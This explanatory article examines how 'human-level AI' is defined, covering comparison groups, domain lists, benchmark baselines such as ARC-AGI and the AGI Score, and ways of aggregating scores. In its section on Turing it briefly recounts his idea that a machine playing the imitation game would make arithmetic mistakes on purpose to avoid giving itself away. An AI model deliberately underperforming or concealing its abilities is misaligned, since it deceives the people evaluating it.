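# Human-level AI defined as matching a typical human across nearly all intellectual domains

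## What does it mean to call an AI human-level?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI whose intellectual abilities are comparable to a person's. Researchers, companies and forecasters have defined it in many ways. One common definition, here called the typical-human standard, requires a system to do at least as well as a typical human in nearly every intellectual domain. A domain is a category people use to compare intellectual ability. It can be a mental faculty (memory), an occupation (bookkeeping) or a kind of task (summarising a document).

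Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does one task or a small set of tasks, however well it does them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is competent across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Definitions differ on how wide that range must be and how competent the system must be, and the typical-human standard is one way to settle both. Superintelligence is well above that standard. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

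The term "human-level" conflates how many domains a system covers with how well it performs in them. A system needs both breadth and skill to meet the typical-human standard. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate.

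### Five things the standard leaves to be fixed

Checking whether an AI meets the standard requires first deciding whom to compare it with, which domains to include, how many of them make up "nearly all", what counts as matching, and under what conditions to make the comparison.

Whether an AI counts as human-level can depend on which people it is compared with. Most adults in the world cannot translate a letter from Portuguese into English, so a program that gets half the sentences right easily beats the typical adult, but it is poor compared with people who read both languages.

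The list of domains is just as open to interpretation. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is partly a physical task, but guessing which cupboard holds the filters and working out an unfamiliar machine surely involve some thought. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, includes a "coffee test" that goes back to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In 2007 he predicted that nobody would ever build a robot able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. If the list includes this task, no system without a body can qualify.

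Whether an AI matches a typical human in "nearly all" domains is a matter of counting, and the count depends on how the domains are divided. An office temp might answer the phone, book rooms and draft letters, but remember nothing from the day before. If a checklist of twenty duties has one line for memory, the temp passes nineteen, or 95 per cent. If memory is split into five lines (names, appointments, instructions and so on), the same person passes nineteen of twenty-four, or 79 per cent. The employer may think that neither figure describes the problem, because half the other duties depend on memory.

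Matching a typical human could mean matching their average result, their reliability or their worst case. Suppose one bookkeeper misplaces a few pounds every month, while another keeps perfect accounts for eleven months and in the twelfth records a payment that nobody made. Their average error over the year could be identical, but few employers would think them equally good. Scores on human tests don't settle whether a machine matches a human. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that such tests rest on the assumption that the people taking them share the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner who passes a learner driver on the theory paper assumes, without testing it, that the learner can recognise a bicycle, but a machine that passed the same paper might not be able to.

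The conditions cover time, cost, tools and help. Someone who fills in a tax return in an hour will do worse than the same person with a free weekend, accounting software and help from a sister who is an accountant. A comparison therefore needs to specify the conditions for the human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a sample of people on the same test that the AI takes. The AI's conditions can vary too. It might run all night, cost more than an accountant's fee, or have a person discard its bad attempts.

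### How the wording took shape

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" and replaces it with a game. He argued that if the meaning of "think" came from common usage, an opinion poll would settle the question, which he called absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

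Turing liked the imitation game because it drew "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The typical-human standard draws the same line by covering only intellectual domains. Turing also specified conditions, which many later definitions lack. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

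Unlike the typical-human standard, though, Turing's game rewards a machine for resembling a person, weaknesses included. In one of his sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing later explains that a machine in the game would make mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy at arithmetic would otherwise give it away. The typical-human standard requires only that a machine do "at least as well" as a person, so it may do far better. Turing's closing hope that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields" is closer to the modern standard than his game is.

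Later researchers compared machines with people more directly. In an early 1970s poll, one of those Müller and Bostrom collected, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked sixty-seven computer scientists about "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Participants at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College estimated when machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence", a much stricter standard than Michie's because a machine lacking any one aspect would not meet it.

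The phrase "artificial general intelligence" comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, about how molecular manufacturing and fully automated military production could destabilise a confrontation between rival powers. His definition survives mostly through quotation. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives it in full as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Later definitions mostly kept the criteria for what a system can be used for, rather than those for what it is like inside.

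Gubrud's coinage had little to do with the term's later success. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he was looking for a book title when Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested the same three words. Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but found the alternatives worse, and he learned of the 1997 paper only some years later. Morris and colleagues report that Legg and Goertzel meant a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In that definition, "typically" describes which tasks people can do. The typical-human standard applies the word to the person instead, which changes the question from what most people can do to how well an ordinary person does it.

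Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace Turing's game with what he called the employment test. In the passage that the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes, AI programs pass if they can perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and the fraction of those jobs they can do measures progress. The test has the advantage that the labour market provides a ready-made list of domains, so nobody has to agree on a theory of intelligence first. It also covers physical work, since the sample occupations on Nilsson's lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner as well as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. MIRI ranked the employment test as more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes as people do and earns the degree.

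### Why Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level"

The phrase "typical human" entered expert surveys through a questionnaire by Müller and Bostrom. In 2012 and 2013 they asked roughly 550 people, most of them AI researchers or participants at AI conferences, when they expected "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...".

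Müller and Bostrom chose both the behavioural definition and the new name deliberately. They wanted to ask, without a long preamble, about a level of intelligence that might surpass people or contribute significantly to research. But they doubted whether anyone can measure intelligence or rank it along a single dimension. Defining the level by what a machine can do avoids this problem, because respondents with opposed theories of the mind can still agree on whether something does a bookkeeper's job. They thought the term "human-level intelligence" was elusive and likely to provoke resistance among respondents. They also kept "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" out of the definition, because such terms would have associated the questionnaire with particular camps and biased the answers.

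The manoeuvre only partly succeeded. Müller and Bostrom's definition drops the phrase "human-level" but still compares the machine with a human, and one expert replied that he or she could not say what a "typical human" is, but still gave an answer. Müller and Bostrom also came to regret the vagueness of "most", which could mean most professions or the professions that most working people have. The two readings can give different results. A machine that could do everything except drive, clean, serve in shops and care for the sick would cover most entries in a register of occupations, but it could not do the jobs of an enormous number of workers.

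### Whether the system is conscious

The typical-human standard concerns what a system can do, so meeting it would not settle whether the system has any subjective experience.

Turing defended this separation against the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt, and knows that it has written it. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, yet we normally rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He accepted that there is some mystery about consciousness, but didn't think anyone had to solve it before finding out how well a machine plays the imitation game.

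That reply may be too quick, since we have reasons to credit other people with experience, such as the similarity of their brains to ours, that do not apply to a computer. The practical argument in Morris and colleagues does not depend on it. Scientists have no agreed method for determining whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could apply a definition of AGI that required consciousness. They therefore define AGI by capabilities and leave out consciousness and sentience, the ability to have feelings. Under this definition, a machine could qualify without being conscious, and being conscious would not be enough to qualify. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a system has a soul.

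### The definitions side by side

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote the definition that the most money depends on. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) reports that under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and an expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

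The charter's definition is stricter than the typical-human standard because it requires the machine to outperform people and work autonomously, but looser because it leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. Morris and colleagues give the examples of artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which may have economic value, as in book sales or a chief executive's career, but need not. They also see a risk of confusing ability with use, because law or custom could prevent a machine from doing valuable work it is capable of.

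The definitions below from Gubrud, Legg and Goertzel, and OpenAI are taken from Morris and colleagues, who quote or paraphrase them.

| Definition | Comparison group | Kind of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | The human player in the game | Typed conversation on any subject |
| Gubrud, 1997 | "The human brain", nobody's in particular | Industrial and military operations that need intelligence |
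| Legg and Goertzel, early 2000s | People in general | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do |
| Nilsson, 2005 | People who ordinarily do the job | Paid jobs, manual ones included |
| Müller and Bostrom, survey of 2012–13 | A typical human | Most human professions |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | "Humans", not further specified | Most economically valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI", 2023 | The median adult who has the relevant skill | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones |

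The definitions cover domains ranging from conversation to roughly the whole economy, so a system could do very well by one definition and badly by another. Musser wrote in September 2026, for example, that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

These definitions are least specific about the comparison group. Most refer to people without saying which people. Müller and Bostrom's definition names a typical human, but a typical human cannot remove an appendix or audit a bank. Under a literal reading, a machine that also could not do these things would be performing those professions "at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom presumably had in mind the typical surgeon and the typical auditor, which is a much higher standard.

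## Who is the typical human?

Testers could compare a system with all adults, well-educated adults, people who practise the skill being tested, or experts in it. Some definitions are stricter and require a machine to do whatever any human can do, which means matching the best person in the world at each task.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, ten of whom draft leases for a living, and a program drafts better leases than two of those ten and any of the other 990 could. The program easily beats the median adult (the one in the middle of a ranking of everybody). It also beats the typical well-educated adult, since most degrees don't teach people to draft leases. But it doesn't match the typical practitioner, because eight of the ten do better work, and it falls even further short of the best property lawyer in the country.

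Education makes more difference in domains that schools teach. A program that is weak at algebra might beat the median adult, who last solved an equation decades ago, but lose to the median graduate. Choosing an educated comparison group can therefore change the result. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who finished upper secondary school.

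Morris and colleagues built the choice of group into a scale of performance:

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans |

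The percentiles rank a system only against skilled adults, who for English writing, for example, are those literate and fluent in English. The lease program beats two of the ten lease drafters, so it ranks at the 20th percentile, below Competent. If the percentiles covered all 1,000 adults, the same leases would put it above the 99th percentile, at Exceptional.

Someone still has to decide who counts as skilled. Suppose forty of the town's landlords once wrote a lease from a template. If they count, the program beats forty-two of fifty skilled people, which puts it at the 84th percentile and comfortably within the Competent level.

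The verdict on a real system has also depended on the comparison group. In ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the test, listed scores of 75.7 per cent for an early version of OpenAI's o3 model and 64.2 per cent for the average person, so o3 did better than a typical human. But it also listed 98 per cent for a "human panel", far above o3's score. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the 98 per cent to one person, about whom almost nothing is public. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the gaps are only approximate.

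### A typical score in every domain is not a typical person

Suppose the comparison group is all adults, and a system passes if it reaches the median in each of ten domains. Half of adults reach the median in any one domain. The share who reach it in all ten depends on whether adults who do well in one domain tend to do well in the others.

If the ten abilities were independent, a person with a one-in-two chance of meeting the standard for each would have a (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of meeting all ten.

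People who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others. Bryan and Mayer (2020) pooled sixty articles that reported correlations between broad mental abilities and found an average correlation between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the statistical model (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). If each ability follows a bell curve and every pair correlates at 0.5, the share of people who clear all ten bars rises to 1 in 11.

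A simple derivation gives each person eleven independent random numbers, Z₀ to Z₁₀, all drawn from the same bell curve. The person's ability is Z₁ − Z₀ in the first domain, Z₂ − Z₀ in the second, and so on. The abilities correlate because Z₀ is subtracted in every domain. Half of the variation in each ability comes from Z₀ and half from the domain's own number, so the correlation between any two abilities is 0.5. (Dividing each ability by √2 would give it the usual standard deviation of 1 but wouldn't change who clears the bar.) The result holds for any set of bell-curve abilities in which every pair correlates at 0.5, because all such sets behave like this one.

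The median of each ability is zero, so a person is above the median in the first domain if Z₁ is greater than Z₀, and in all ten if Z₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. All eleven come from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and a person has a 1 in 11 chance of being above the median in all ten domains.

The same argument applies to "nearly all" domains. A person misses exactly one bar when their Z₀ ranks second from the bottom, which also has a 1 in 11 chance. So 2 people in 11 clear nine or more bars. In general, a person clears at least k of n bars when their Z₀ is among the lowest n − k + 1 of n + 1 numbers, which has probability (n − k + 1)/(n + 1).

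| Bars cleared, out of ten | Share of people if abilities are independent | Share if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 62% | 55% |
| At least 7 | 17% | 36% |
| At least 8 | 5.5% | 27% |
| At least 9 | 1.1% | 18% |
| All 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

A system that is typical in all ten domains is not like a typical person, because ten people in eleven do worse than it in at least one. The system is not necessarily cleverer than those people, since someone who falls below the median in two domains may be brilliant in the other eight. If the system is exactly at the median in every domain, ten people in eleven also beat it in at least one, because only one person in eleven is below the median in all ten.

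The figure of 1 in 11 depends on the correlation. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) quotes a general formula that gives 1/(n + 1) at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.66, the top of Bryan and Mayer's range, the formula gives about 15 per cent for ten domains, which is still a small minority. The share could also be much lower than 1 in 11 if the domains are occupations, because people specialise, and someone who spends years learning surgery has less time to learn tax law.

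A US Air Force study of body measurements is the best-known demonstration that average people are rare. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) took the records of 4,063 flying personnel and chose ten measurements that are useful for designing clothes. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which covered roughly the middle 25 to 30 per cent. He then eliminated the men who were not average, one measurement at a time. After height, 1,055 men remained, then 302 after chest circumference and 143 after sleeve length. The next six measurements reduced the number to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2, and the tenth, crotch length, eliminated the last two men. Daniels thought that measurements for cockpits or seats would have given much the same result.

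Daniels's result is harsher than anything the typical-human standard for intelligence implies. A man could fall outside his band by being too tall as well as too short, whereas the typical-human standard sets only a minimum for each ability. About a quarter of the men met a typical one of his requirements, while half of all people reach the median on a given ability. But in both cases, requirements that are individually undemanding can rule out nearly everyone when combined.

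### Should most people fail a test of human-level intelligence?

People are the standard example of general intelligence, so it seems odd to call a test "human-level" if ten people in eleven would fail it. This objection is stronger against definitions based on experts. Anthony Aguirre's chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, in Keep the Future Human, defines "full" AGI as doing essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. Aguirre accepts that no human has this kind of intelligence, and compares it to a large collection of top experts combined. Someone who hears that "human-level" AI is decades away, without knowing how much the definition demands, may conclude that machines are far behind ordinary people when they are behind only the best physicists, novelists and negotiators.

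For even half of all people to pass in all ten domains, the bar in each would have to drop to about the 14th percentile, on the assumptions behind the figure of 1 in 11. A system that only just met that bar would be worse than about six in seven people in every domain, and it is hard to see why anyone would consider it a milestone.

The reply to the complaint is that an AI competes with humanity's whole range of abilities, not with one person at a time. A hospital thinking of buying a program to read X-rays would compare it with radiologists rather than with a typical person. A company can run copies of one system in a hospital, a law firm and a school at once, and each copy has to do as well as whoever does the work there now. Many of the consequences people expect from AGI, such as faster scientific research, also depend on abilities that most people lack.

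This reply is right about what to measure if the aim is to predict AI's effects on jobs or science, but it doesn't show that "typical human" is a good name for the resulting standard. A system that matches the typical radiologist, the typical lawyer and the typical teacher has a combination of skills that probably no human has, even though each skill is ordinary within its profession.

A compromise is to compare the system with a typical adult who has had, say, a month's training in the task. Most adults don't know the rules of chess, so a program that only avoided illegal moves would beat the median untrained adult. To beat someone who had practised for a month, it would have to play reasonably well. This approach works better for bookkeeping or basic programming than for surgery, which nobody can perform safely after a month's training.

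Variety among people makes the median less informative, but a median still exists, as it does for height, so Aguirre goes too far in concluding that there is no "human level" at all. Aguirre's own solution is to use several grades, with separate names for systems at the average human level, at expert level and beyond. Daniels similarly told engineers to decide how many people had to fit through a doorway and choose its height accordingly, because a door built for the man of average height makes about half the men stoop. With AI, an employer considering whether to replace staff needs the typical practitioner as the comparison group, while a psychologist studying ordinary reasoning has good reason to use all adults.

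### How testers measure people

After choosing a comparison group, testers still have to recruit some of its members, give them the same tasks as the AI, and turn the results into a number. Many testers don't collect this human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers with one and 305 without.

ARC Prize did test people on a large scale for ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the grid puzzles described above. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that 407 people came to 90-minute sessions in a conference room and worked alone at computers. Each received $115 to $150 for taking part, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. Together they made 13,405 attempts, counting any puzzle that stayed on the screen for more than five seconds as one, and 62 per cent succeeded.

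Chollet and colleagues then kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, or at least one part of it, within their first two tries. After this selection, they report a success rate of 66 per cent across all attempts and 75 per cent when averaged by puzzle. ARC Prize's launch page lists 60 per cent for the average test-taker and 100 per cent for the "human panel". The LessWrong post considers only the 120 puzzles ARC Prize uses to rank AI systems. On average, about 4.8 people solved each of these, out of the nine or ten who typically tried, so the post puts average human performance at 53 per cent or lower.

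How GPT-5.2 compares with humans depends on which of these figures is used. The post gives this OpenAI model, which newer ones have since overtaken, a score of 52.9 per cent. That is roughly equal to the average person's score by the post's calculation, somewhat below it by ARC Prize's, and about half the panel's score.

The panel's 100 per cent is a collective score. It was guaranteed because Chollet and colleagues discarded the puzzles that fewer than two people solved. Even without that rule, a panel would do far better than its individual members. If nine people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, there is a 99.6 per cent chance that at least two of them will solve it. *H-ARC* (2024) reported a similar gap on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Workers recruited over the internet averaged 76.2 per cent on one set and 64.2 per cent on another, but 790 of the 800 puzzles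 were solved by at least one person.

The two-solver rule also lets some very hard puzzles through. As the post points out, a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve will sometimes get two or more solvers by luck. With nine people trying, this happens about 26 per cent of the time. The fact that at least two people solved a puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a typical person could.

Paying people a bonus for each correct answer can unintentionally discourage them from persisting with hard problems. ARC Prize paid such a bonus but gave people a fixed time rather than a fixed number of puzzles. According to the post, people could earn the most by quickly abandoning difficult puzzles and looking for easier ones. Each abandoned puzzle counted as a failure if it had been on the screen for more than five seconds. The averages probably understate what the same people could have done with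 more patience, although nobody knows by how much.

Even with 407 people, the sample is unlikely to be a random selection of adults, because participants had signed up to solve puzzles and about 30 per cent of those who registered didn't turn up. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and any of the recorded personal details, including occupation, mathematical background and experience with puzzles. They take this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving and not specialised knowledge. The finding also suggests that a different mix of occupations would not have changed the average much, but it doesn't show how well people who would never volunteer for such a session would do.

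Online samples are cheaper, but participants who are paid by the task may click through without reading. *GAIN* (2026) is a benchmark in which the test-taker decides whether to comply with a norm, deviate from it or escalate the matter. To detect inattentive participants, it includes dummy scenarios that tell them which answer to select. Seven participants judged each of the 1,200 real scenarios, following the same instructions as the AI models. *GAIN* also excluded people under 23, students, full-time homemakers and anyone without work experience, so its human baseline represents the typical worker rather than the typical person.

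*TasteVal* (2026) used a far more select group for its test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant, and the best attempt became the "expert baseline". This baseline is higher than a typical expert's score, so a system could fall short of it and still do better than most of the experts. By contrast, ARC Prize recently replaced the second-best player with the median player as the baseline for its newest test, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

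Readers can allow for such choices only if testers disclose them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks developers to report anything about the recruitment that was likely to bias the sample, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Under the standard, developers who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

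## Which intellectual domains count, and how many are nearly all?

Researchers have divided the intellect into mental faculties, occupations and tasks, and the same weakness can look minor or severe depending on the division. For example, an assistant that forgets everything overnight fails only memory on a list of ten faculties. It fails nearly every job on a list of occupations, because few jobs can be done without remembering earlier days' work. It may not fail anything on a list of tasks that each take under an hour.

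Psychologists have a century of tests for faculties such as reasoning and hearing, but a list of faculties leaves out the know-how that people pick up in a trade. Someone with an excellent memory and a sharp mind can't price a second-hand tractor without that know-how.

A list of occupations, as in Nilsson's employment test, leaves out unpaid activities such as comforting a friend or following the plot of a film. It also counts some skills repeatedly, since receptionists, estate agents and school secretaries all write polite emails. The list also changes as machines improve. "Computer" was once the job title of a person who did sums, and the occupation disappeared when machines took over the work.

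Tasks are the easiest to test because each has a beginning, an end and a way to score it. But a list of tasks leaves out deciding what to do next, or noticing that the assigned task is the wrong one. The list is also never complete. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object that defining AGI by performance would require testing it on an ever-growing set of tasks.

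### Ten abilities, ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The domains they count are mental faculties, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence.

The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at mazes also tend to be good at rotating shapes in their heads, but are no better than others at spelling, mazes and rotation probably draw on a shared ability. A century of such studies produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

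Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten components worth ten points each. The total is the "AGI Score", and a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025:

| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from missing letters to essays | 6 | 10 |
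| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit alone can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
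| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These results are from 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, and nobody seems to have published an AGI Score for a model released in 2026.

Hendrycks and colleagues base the score on a large number of task descriptions rather than a fixed exam. They give sample questions and often set a pass mark on an existing benchmark. Anyone can do the marking, and two markers may disagree. One point, for example, depends on a card-sorting test. The test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 didn't earn the point, which requires fewer than fifteen errors.

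To test memory storage, a tester might introduce the AI to several fictional people, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, then ask in a new session which person is the botanist. The new session prevents the AI from looking back at the earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's context window (the text it can work on at once), but this takes a lot of computing power and stops working when a project takes weeks.

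Some of the pass marks are set above the level of a typical well-educated adult. A system passes the test of quickly listing uses for a pencil by matching such an adult. The pass mark for each science, however, is the top grade on an American Advanced Placement exam, which by the paper's estimate often puts a student at about the 80th percentile of those who take it, though passing two of the three sciences is enough for full marks in science. A system at the human median on Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test, gets half marks and needs to reach the 90th percentile for full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested. Most people with a degree would probably fall short of that, so a machine could match a typical graduate in every domain and still score well below 100.

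A zero doesn't always mean that the model lacks the ability. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks, with no partial credit, and GPT-5 got neither point. But *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an essay co-written by one of the paper's authors, reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent on part of one of those benchmarks. People average 88.9 per cent on that part, and an OpenAI model from the previous year scored 43.8. The zero for memory storage is closer to a real absence of the ability, because developers freeze these models after training and each new session starts without any memory of the last.

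### How to add up the domains

Hendrycks and colleagues average the scores on their ten components, so a system can offset a failure in one with success in others. They warn that this average can mislead, because a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

The method of combining scores makes no difference to a system with full marks everywhere. Its average is 100 and so is its lowest score. But the typical-human standard requires only "nearly all" domains, and below full marks the methods diverge:

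| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten domains | 27% | 57% |
| Median of the ten domains | 25% | 50% |
| Domains with at least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Domains with full marks | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, which makes its overall geometric mean zero, even though its geometric mean over the other nine domains is 58 per cent.

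The typical-human standard counts the domains that a system passes. GPT-5 has full marks in two of the ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues: reading and writing, and mathematics. It may match a typical adult in more than two, because the pass marks are often above a typical adult's level, but the published scores don't show how many. Splitting the domains changes the share that GPT-5 passes, from 20 per cent of the ten domains to 45 per cent of the 47 parts that Hendrycks and colleagues break them into. It has full marks in 21 of those parts and zero in 18.

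A mean can still rule out severe weaknesses if the threshold is high enough. If ten domains average 95 per cent, their shortfalls total 50 percentage points, so no domain can score below 50 per cent. At an average of 90 per cent, the shortfalls total 100 points, so one domain can score zero. Khoja used a 95 per cent threshold when he forecast the public release of an AGI by this definition, giving a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. A system could pass that threshold while scoring just over 50 per cent on memory storage.

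Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an alternative to the mean. He starts from a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains. When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The lower p is, the less a high score in one domain makes up for a low score in another. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent and GPT-5 24 per cent. (He uses a slightly earlier total for GPT-5, with a mean of 58.) A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score 90 by the ordinary mean and less than 40 by Fourati's measure.

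Fourati justifies the penalty by arguing that mental abilities depend on one another. People with limited working memory, for example, reason less well however much they know. This is a good reason to doubt the ordinary mean, but his own figure for GPT-5 reflects an arbitrary constant as much as it does the model. He reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent, when the true value is 0, because he replaces each zero score with one millionth to keep the mean above 0. With ten domains, a constant a thousand times smaller would halve the result to about 8 per cent.

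He also argues that 24 per cent is more realistic than 58 because it is closer to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were between 10 and 18 per cent. But the two scales are unrelated, so the percentages could be close by accident. GPT-5.2 later scored about three times GPT-5's higher result on those puzzles, which would not be a good reason to conclude that its abilities had become three times better balanced.

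A small improvement can also change the overall score by very different amounts under different rules. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent on memory storage and is otherwise identical. On the published profile, this raises the ordinary mean from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 0 to 54. Whether the successor is slightly better or much better depends on the work, just as being unable to hear hardly affects a translator of novels but stops a conference interpreter from doing the job. No value of p is therefore right for every purpose, and a definition that relies on "nearly all" would be better if it specified how many domains a system must pass and how low it may score in the rest.

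### Comparing each faculty with people

In a Google DeepMind study, Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. They don't calculate a total.

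The two lists of ten overlap only partly. The AGI Score has separate components for mathematics and reading, but Burnell and colleagues don't count either as a faculty and list attention and metacognition instead. They also leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they want testers to measure it separately. Removing speed from the AGI Score would raise GPT-5's result from 57 to 60 per cent.

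In their procedure, testers first give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that could not have been in its training data, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. The human sample then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty.

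This puts every faculty on a common scale, which the AGI Score lacks. GPT-5 got 40 per cent of the available marks in both vision and memory retrieval, but that doesn't show whether it is equally far behind people in each.

Burnell and colleagues overstate what a good profile would show, however. They write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". Such a system beats half the sample in each faculty, but not the same half each time. On the assumptions behind the earlier ten-domain calculation, a system just above every median would match only about one person in eleven in all ten faculties. Their similar claim about the 99th percentile is much more accurate, because even if the faculties were unrelated, about 90 per cent of people would be below the 99th percentile in all ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

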